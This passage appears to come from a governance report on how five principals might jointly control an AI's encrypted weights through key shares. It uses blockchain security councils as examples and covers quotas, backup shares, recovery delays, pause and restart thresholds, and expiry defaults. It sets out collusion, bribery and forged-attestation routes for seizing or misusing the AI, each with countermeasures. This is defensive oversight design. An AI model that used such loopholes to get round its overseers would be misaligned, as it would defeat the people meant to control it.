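A high quota is harmful when safety depends on the council stepping in. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives an example from June 2024, in which ten of a network's 13 council members had to agree before the council could act. The OP Foundation could switch the network into a mode that let the foundation submit a false result, which the council then had seven days to reverse. The foundation could therefore submit a false result, bribe four members to do nothing, and take all the money in the network's bridge after a week. If the quota were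 13 out of 13, bribing one member would be enough.

L2BEAT has since tightened its definition. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* explains that nobody should be able to push through a fake withdrawal, or permanently block a real one, without at least 75% of the council. The five principals should apply the same test to each of their powers. Requiring four votes to release the weights protects them because nothing is released if the vote fails. But if cancelling a suspicious release also took four votes, any two principals could let the theft proceed by not voting.

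In April 2026 the council of Arbitrum, another rollup, used its emergency powers after the KelpDAO theft. It moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from a wallet linked to the thieves into a frozen one. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that nine of the 12 members (75%) voted in favour, after what one member called "countless hours of debates". The council announced the freeze about three days after the theft.

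*Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Exploit* (Frances, 2026) explains that only a vote under Arbitrum's formal governance process can move the frozen ether again. In December, holders of Arbitrum's token ARB were voting on other funds, frozen after the Binance theft. *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (CoinLab, 2026) reports 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the required 150 million. Leaving the final decision to a vote lets a small council act quickly without also deciding who gets the money. But a council that can move ether out of a thief's wallet could presumably move it out of an honest owner's too. The principals would do better to give an emergency group a key that can only pause the AI.

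### Backup shares

The charter fixes the principals' quota at four, so they cannot reduce the risk of lockout by lowering it. They can instead make each share harder to lose. The table compares four ways to do this, assuming that every copy or official faces the same independent 10% risks.

| Arrangement with a quota of four | Capture | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One share for each principal | 0.046% | 8.1% |
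| Each principal keeps a second copy of its share | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| Each principal splits its share among three officials, any two of whom can use it | 0.0003% | 0.74% |
| One share for each principal, with monthly checks and replacement | At most 0.046% | About 0.9% |

A second copy nearly eliminates lockout, but it makes capture 12 times as likely because a thief has two places to look. The split among officials reduces both risks, although three people in one ministry are unlikely to be fully independent. In the monthly check, each key holder helps decrypt a harmless test file. If one cannot, the other four reshare the key and give her a new share, so a lockout requires two losses in the same month. Combining the monthly check with the split seems best for most groups, since neither weakens the quota.

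Replacing shares can also let a losing coalition recover the key. In the toy example of Shamir's scheme, B's share was 39, at x = 2. Suppose B falsely reports it lost, and the others give B a replacement on the same curve, 94 at x = 6. If B secretly keeps the old share, A, B and C have four points and can recover the key, 42, even though they are only three principals. To prevent this, the group has to move everyone to a new curve whenever it replaces a share.

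A spare share in a neutral custodian's safe creates a similar problem. If the custodian holds a sixth point on the curve, A, B and C can get a fourth share by corrupting or robbing him. The principals could instruct him to release the share only after four signed votes. Each principal would store its signing key separately from its share, so that a principal who had lost its share could still vote for recovery. Because the custodian could disobey, the principals could also divide the spare share among several custodians in different countries.

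### Delays that lower the quota

If D's government collapses and E's officials die in a fire, A, B and C cannot recover the key under a rule that always requires four principals. With a time delay, three principals could request recovery and notify the others, and the custodian would supply the fourth share if nobody objected within, say, 90 days.

A, B and C can exploit this by keeping D and E from objecting. A could block the notice on its network, or the three could bribe the officials who are supposed to read it, much as the OP Foundation could have bribed four council members to let seven days pass. The principals should send the notice by several routes, at least one of them outside A's control, and accept an objection from any one principal.

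Longer delays give the other principals more time to notice misuse but leave the AI unusable for longer after a real disaster. L2BEAT cut its minimum challenge period from seven days to five in April 2026, according to its *Methodology & Framework*. The five principals have less reason to hurry when decrypting the weights, because a wrongful release is permanent. They could allow 90 days for decryption and much less for restoring an approved service.

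### Stopping with fewer votes than starting

If B discovers that version 8 is helping users to attack hospitals, collecting four votes to stop it may take too long. The principals could let any two of them pause the AI and require four to restart it. An attacker would then need only two keys to pause it, and would have an 8.1% chance of getting them within a year, given the risks above. If one key were enough, the chance would be 41%. A pause could also become permanent if the principals had lost two shares without noticing and needed the key to reload the weights.

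A host can use a pause to steal the model. Restarting may require the key holders to send partial decryptions to a machine, which lets A present a forged attestation. A and one ally could pause the AI repeatedly until the others approved restarts out of habit. The principals could make this harder by ending each pause automatically unless three of them extended it, and by keeping the weights loaded in the enclave during a pause, so that the key holders don't have to send partial decryptions to restart the AI.

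The opposite arrangement lets a small group keep a service running. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes a rollup in which any three of 12 council members can in principle take over if the normal operator stops or blocks users, so blocking a takeover would require ten members to refuse. L2BEAT doubts, however, that the council could run the necessary machines in time. If the five principals copied this rule with a quota of two, A could cause an outage and then take over with one ally. The emergency operators should therefore be able to run only the version that four principals last approved, and only on machines outside A's control.

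### What happens when an approval expires

Fires, holidays and disagreements can prevent an approval from being renewed, so the principals have to choose what the machines do by default. If the default is to switch the AI off, any two principals can shut it down by not signing, and A may be able to do so alone by blocking the delivery of signatures. If the default is to keep the AI running under its old rules, any two can keep a dangerous version in use by refusing to approve a safer one. A majority's power to extend old chip licences has a similar weakness. In each case, a coalition too small to pass a decision can get the outcome it wants by waiting, if the default suits it.

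Switching off is the safer default for an AI that could help somebody seize power, because the principals can reverse a shutdown if they still have the key. It would be a poor default for a model that hospitals or power grids rely on. These services could fall back to an older, weaker model that has no access to dangerous capabilities and that four principals had already approved for this purpose. A could still force the fallback by blocking signatures, but it would gain only the use of a model that the others had judged safe to leave running.

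A reserve of signed approvals, like ICANN's nine months of signatures, would prevent accidental expiry. But if A holds the reserve, A can keep the AI running after B and C withdraw their support. The principals could store the reserve with a custodian outside A's territory who releases one week's approval at a time, and let any two principals cancel the rest. The approved program would also have to check for a fresh signature from the custodian, so that A could not use approvals it had copied earlier.
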